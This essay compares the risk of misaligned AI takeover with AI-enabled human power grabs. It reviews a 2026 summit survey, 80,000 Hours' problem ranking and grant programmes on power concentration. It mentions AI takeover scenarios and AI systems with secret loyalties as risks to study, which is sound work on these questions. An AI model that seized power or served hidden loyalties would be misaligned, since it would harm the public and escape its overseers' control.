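Alignment research makes AI takeover less likely, but its success could also remove the fear of misaligned AI that might deter people from plotting a power grab. In the worked example, there is a 75% chance of no AI takeover, which includes a 5% chance of a human power grab. If that proportion stayed the same, about one in fifteen prevented takeovers would be replaced by a power grab. The proportion would be higher if plotters became more willing to trust their AI.

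The clearest trade-off is in merging AI developers, which would ease the race between them but concentrate power. 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to control the only developer could itself encourage reckless gambles. Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill favour an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI but hire several competing companies to build it. She acknowledges that this would work only if no company got far ahead by using AI that rapidly improves itself.

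Suppose merging all the developers would cut the risk of takeover from 25% to 20% but raise the risk of a power grab from 5% to 12%. If the outcomes are equally bad, the merger does more harm than good, because it removes five percentage points of risk and adds seven. The merger is worthwhile only if a power grab is less than about 71% (5 ÷ 7) as bad as a takeover. Someone who agrees with Davidson about human rulers should oppose the merger, while someone who shares Alexander's view of secure dictators might support it.

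## What has changed in funding and career advice

Since 2024, several funders and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours have begun to treat the concentration of power among a few people as a problem separate from AI takeover. They mostly argued that it could be very bad and that few people were working on it, and none of them publicly used a probability to justify the change. Publicly recorded funding for this problem is still small compared with spending on misalignment. A survey of people who attended a private meeting in 2026 is the clearest sign that specialists want that to change.

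### A vote for more work on human takeover

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public.

In one question, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't cover who would end up in control, so the answers can't be divided between AI takeover, human power grabs and outcomes that nobody controls. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future after today's humans had gone, while another wondered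 how much control most people have over their lives now.

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover (for example, a permanent authoritarian state) had the highest average, +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for it. Work on making good futures even better averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

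That last average is very close to zero. The 59 answers sum to −8 points, so the average would have been exactly zero if eight people had answered one step higher. The answers for human takeover sum to +46.

The negative result also came almost entirely from people who expected AGI relatively late. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Respondents whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

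Urgency may explain the difference. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 thinks researchers have three years to get alignment right, while someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think researchers have time to solve the problem with their current resources. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

People who want more work on human takeover don't necessarily think it is more likely than AI takeover. The survey gives no probability for either, and the respondents who explained their answers gave other reasons. One had mainly considered which problems were most neglected. Another thought politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand.

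### Did the invitations and memos shape the answers?

A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen many attendees because they shared a particular set of ideas. Prominent members of that group had then written memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put those memos high on the reading list. The critic thought that polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the result as the opinion of the field's leaders mostly amplified existing voices. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

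The organiser who replied partly agreed, accepting that the programme included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people took the survey after reading them. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ordering memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from aligned AI got many votes, while some that the organisers had first highlighted got fewer. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full programme, but didn't have complete data on this.

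The reply reasonably answers the charge that the memos created the result. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about invitations, because people who already agreed with the memos would also have voted for them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

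The critic also pointed out that the question about resources can be read in two ways. If the total budget is fixed, anyone who wants more for one problem has to take it from another, and misaligned AI is an obvious one to take from because it already gets so much attention. If the budget can grow, a respondent could ask for more of everything. The −0.14 may therefore reflect both people who think misalignment work has too much money and people who were only balancing their answers.

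For these reasons, the survey is good evidence of what one influential group wanted in early 2026, but weak evidence of what AI safety researchers in general wanted. It also did not measure whether anyone moved money or changed jobs.

### Second on the 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours had already changed its advice by then. From 2016 it ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem in the world, but its main article on them was mostly about misaligned systems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), published in June, announced a new profile of AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. An older profile on "stable totalitarianism" had covered a similar concern as an emerging challenge, but the new one ranked higher and focused on people using AI.

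In its announcement, 80,000 Hours gave no probability for such power grabs and said it wasn't sure how likely or how severe they would be. Given how few people were working on them, it thought they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover. It added that the problem might prove less pressing once more people had studied it, or might add little risk if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

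This argument is based on how neglected a risk is, so it can favour the less likely of two risks. Published estimates comparing the two can't have contributed much to it, because Tom Davidson's estimates of 10% for a coup in the United States came out in July and August 2025, and the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% came out that October. 80,000 Hours might have heard similar figures privately, but it didn't give them as its reason.

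Forethought's arguments are a more likely cause. Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups on 15 April 2025, and 80,000 Hours dates the first version of its profile to the same month. Rose Hadshar worked on both. 80,000 Hours also says its ranking draws on research and advice from organisations including Forethought and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

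80,000 Hours still made the final decision itself. According to the description of its methods reproduced in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it assigns one person to gather views from inside and outside the organisation before it settles its list, and it regularly surveys experts and advisers who share its values. A change of strategy probably influenced the decision too. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and the June announcement describes the new ranking as part of that change.

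By January 2026, when Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced 80,000 Hours' list with numbers, "extreme power concentration" was second, behind power-seeking AI systems and ahead of engineered pandemics. The new name is broader than "power grabs". Gradual disempowerment, an outcome that nobody controls, ranked below both kinds of takeover, among the "emerging priorities".

The updated profile gives numbers for some things that could lead to concentrated power, such as a Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. But 80,000 Hours describes the overall probability of extreme power concentration only as "high enough to be very concerning".

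Despite the problem's high ranking, 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind but not to work on it directly for now, because badly planned efforts could backfire and there are few jobs. It thinks working on the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option for someone well placed to do so. It is especially hopeful about people who can train AI to follow the law, check AI systems for tampering, or build tools that help the public reason and coordinate.

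### From broad grants to a narrower field

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was funding work on power concentration before Forethought published its report. Its grant program, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million in total, with individual projects expected to cost $100,000 to $500,000. Its two rounds of review began in July and October 2024. The institute has since awarded 13 grants and allocated the money.

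Most of the projects that the institute describes deal with the power of AI companies, public opinion or surveillance, and few with an outright seizure of power:

- The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* will investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and military systems.
- CalMatters and The Markup, two news organisations, will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
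- OpenMined will build a system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies each time they use it.
- Another team will review laws on mass surveillance and look for weaknesses that someone could exploit to concentrate power.

The institute argued that AI was already on course to concentrate power and that there would be "no going back". It gave no probability, and it wanted partly to find out who was working on the problem. One of its grants pays for probability estimates rather than being based on them. Formation Research will use the money to build a model that estimates the chances of different kinds of "lock-in", in which a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time.

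80,000 Hours wrote that, as of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Two more offers followed in 2026.

The first was Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February. Forethought offered funding, introductions to experts and help setting up projects, and people could apply without a concrete idea. It didn't say how much funding or how many places were available. This call is directly linked to the coup report, because Forethought suggested that applicants work on the safeguards listed there.

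The second, and potentially much larger, was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July. Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, but was willing to go outside that range. It also offered to support individuals who wanted to move into the field, usually for about three months. The money could, for example, pay for a postdoc or free a law professor from teaching.

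Longview Philanthropy had a narrower focus than the Future of Life Institute. It asked for work on a specific way that AI could concentrate power, or on a defence against it, rather than on AI safety or existing inequality in general. Its twelve priorities include secret loyalties, autonomous weapons and the oversight of AI in government. Another covers the gradual process by which governments could come to depend on revenue from AI instead of on their citizens. Funding for work on power concentration can therefore support some work on outcomes that nobody controls.

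Longview says it didn't base its decision on probability. It says it lacks "detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold", but thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps will happen within five years. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the programme officer who launched the call said power concentration might be one of the world's most important and neglected problems.

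Longview's account of the danger suggests that Forethought's report influenced Longview. Both describe AI systems with "singular" loyalties, secret loyalties, and a few people with exclusive access to the best AI. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 call used none of these terms. The evidence that the summit survey influenced Longview is weaker. Longview's deadline came five months after the survey, but funders usually plan a programme of this size well in advance, and some of the same people may have influenced both the survey and the programme.

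Political events may have mattered more than any of these organisations said. Longview Philanthropy cites trends in AI capabilities, but its interest in government surveillance and in the limits that AI companies set for government customers could be a response to current politics. It refuses proposals that are partisan or aimed at influencing elections, so it has good reason not to name a president as its motive. The lack of a stated political reason is only weak evidence that politics played no part.

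There is less to report about dedicated fellowships. 80,000 Hours points readers to one that the Future of Life Foundation ran on using AI to improve human reasoning. Better reasoning might help people notice and resist a power grab, but the fellowship's subject is much wider. In memos for the 2026 summit, attendees described a shortage of talent, rather than money, as the main limit on AI safety. One survey respondent complained that most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies. Longview's support for career changes is a response to this kind of shortage, but Longview hasn't said how many people it will fund.

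### The gap with misalignment

Spending on misalignment is far larger, although the available figures cover different periods and aren't annual budgets.

Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that Coefficient Giving expects to spend roughly $40 million, or more if the applications are good enough, through a call for technical AI safety research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant.

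| Programme or grant | Main subject | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Power concentration | Up to $4 million | Awarded to 13 projects |
| Longview Philanthropy | Power concentration | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for each grant | Applications closed; no total stated |
| Coefficient Giving's technical call | AI safety research | About $40 million | Planned |
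| Redwood Research | AI safety research | $36 million | Granted |

Redwood's grant alone is nine times the maximum total that the Future of Life Institute offered to all its recipients. Longview could narrow the gap considerably. If it made 20 grants of a hypothetical $1 million each, they would total half of Coefficient Giving's technical call.

Some of the money for misalignment also helps prevent power grabs. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, the technical call issued under the funder's old name, includes research on "sophisticated misbehavior" in language models that could also help expose secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood among organisations interested in power concentration. Dividing the sums in the table would therefore overstate how neglected power grabs are.

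Counts of people have the same problem but show a similar gap. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the number working on many other AI risks is in the tens. If the few dozen people working on power concentration number 30 to 50, then 20 to 33 times as many work on alignment and control. That ratio is lower than the factor of 100 that Hadshar gave Qureshi, which covered all work to prevent extinction. It is still well above 5 to 1, the ratio that would offset a power grab being one-fifth as likely as takeover.

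None of these figures shows that resources have moved from misalignment to power grabs. The Future of Life Institute's 13 grants are a recorded increase in work on power concentration. The offers from Forethought and Longview show that money is available, but neither has published a list of awards. 80,000 Hours has changed its ranking, but that doesn't show how many readers changed careers as a result.

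Coefficient Giving's plans are even harder to interpret. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, the funder said it expected its giving in that area to keep growing that year. It also planned to shift staff time from open calls to finding important gaps itself. Preventing power grabs could be one of those gaps, but AI governance also includes many measures against misaligned AI, so we can't tell much from growth in the total about how much goes to each.

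The next increase in AI safety funding, which Stan reports depends on AI companies' stock-market listings, may make a shift harder to detect. If the money arrives, spending on work to prevent power grabs could triple while its share of the total stayed the same or fell. That might satisfy the summit respondents who wanted to expand everything, but those who had a fixed budget in mind would not have got what they asked for.
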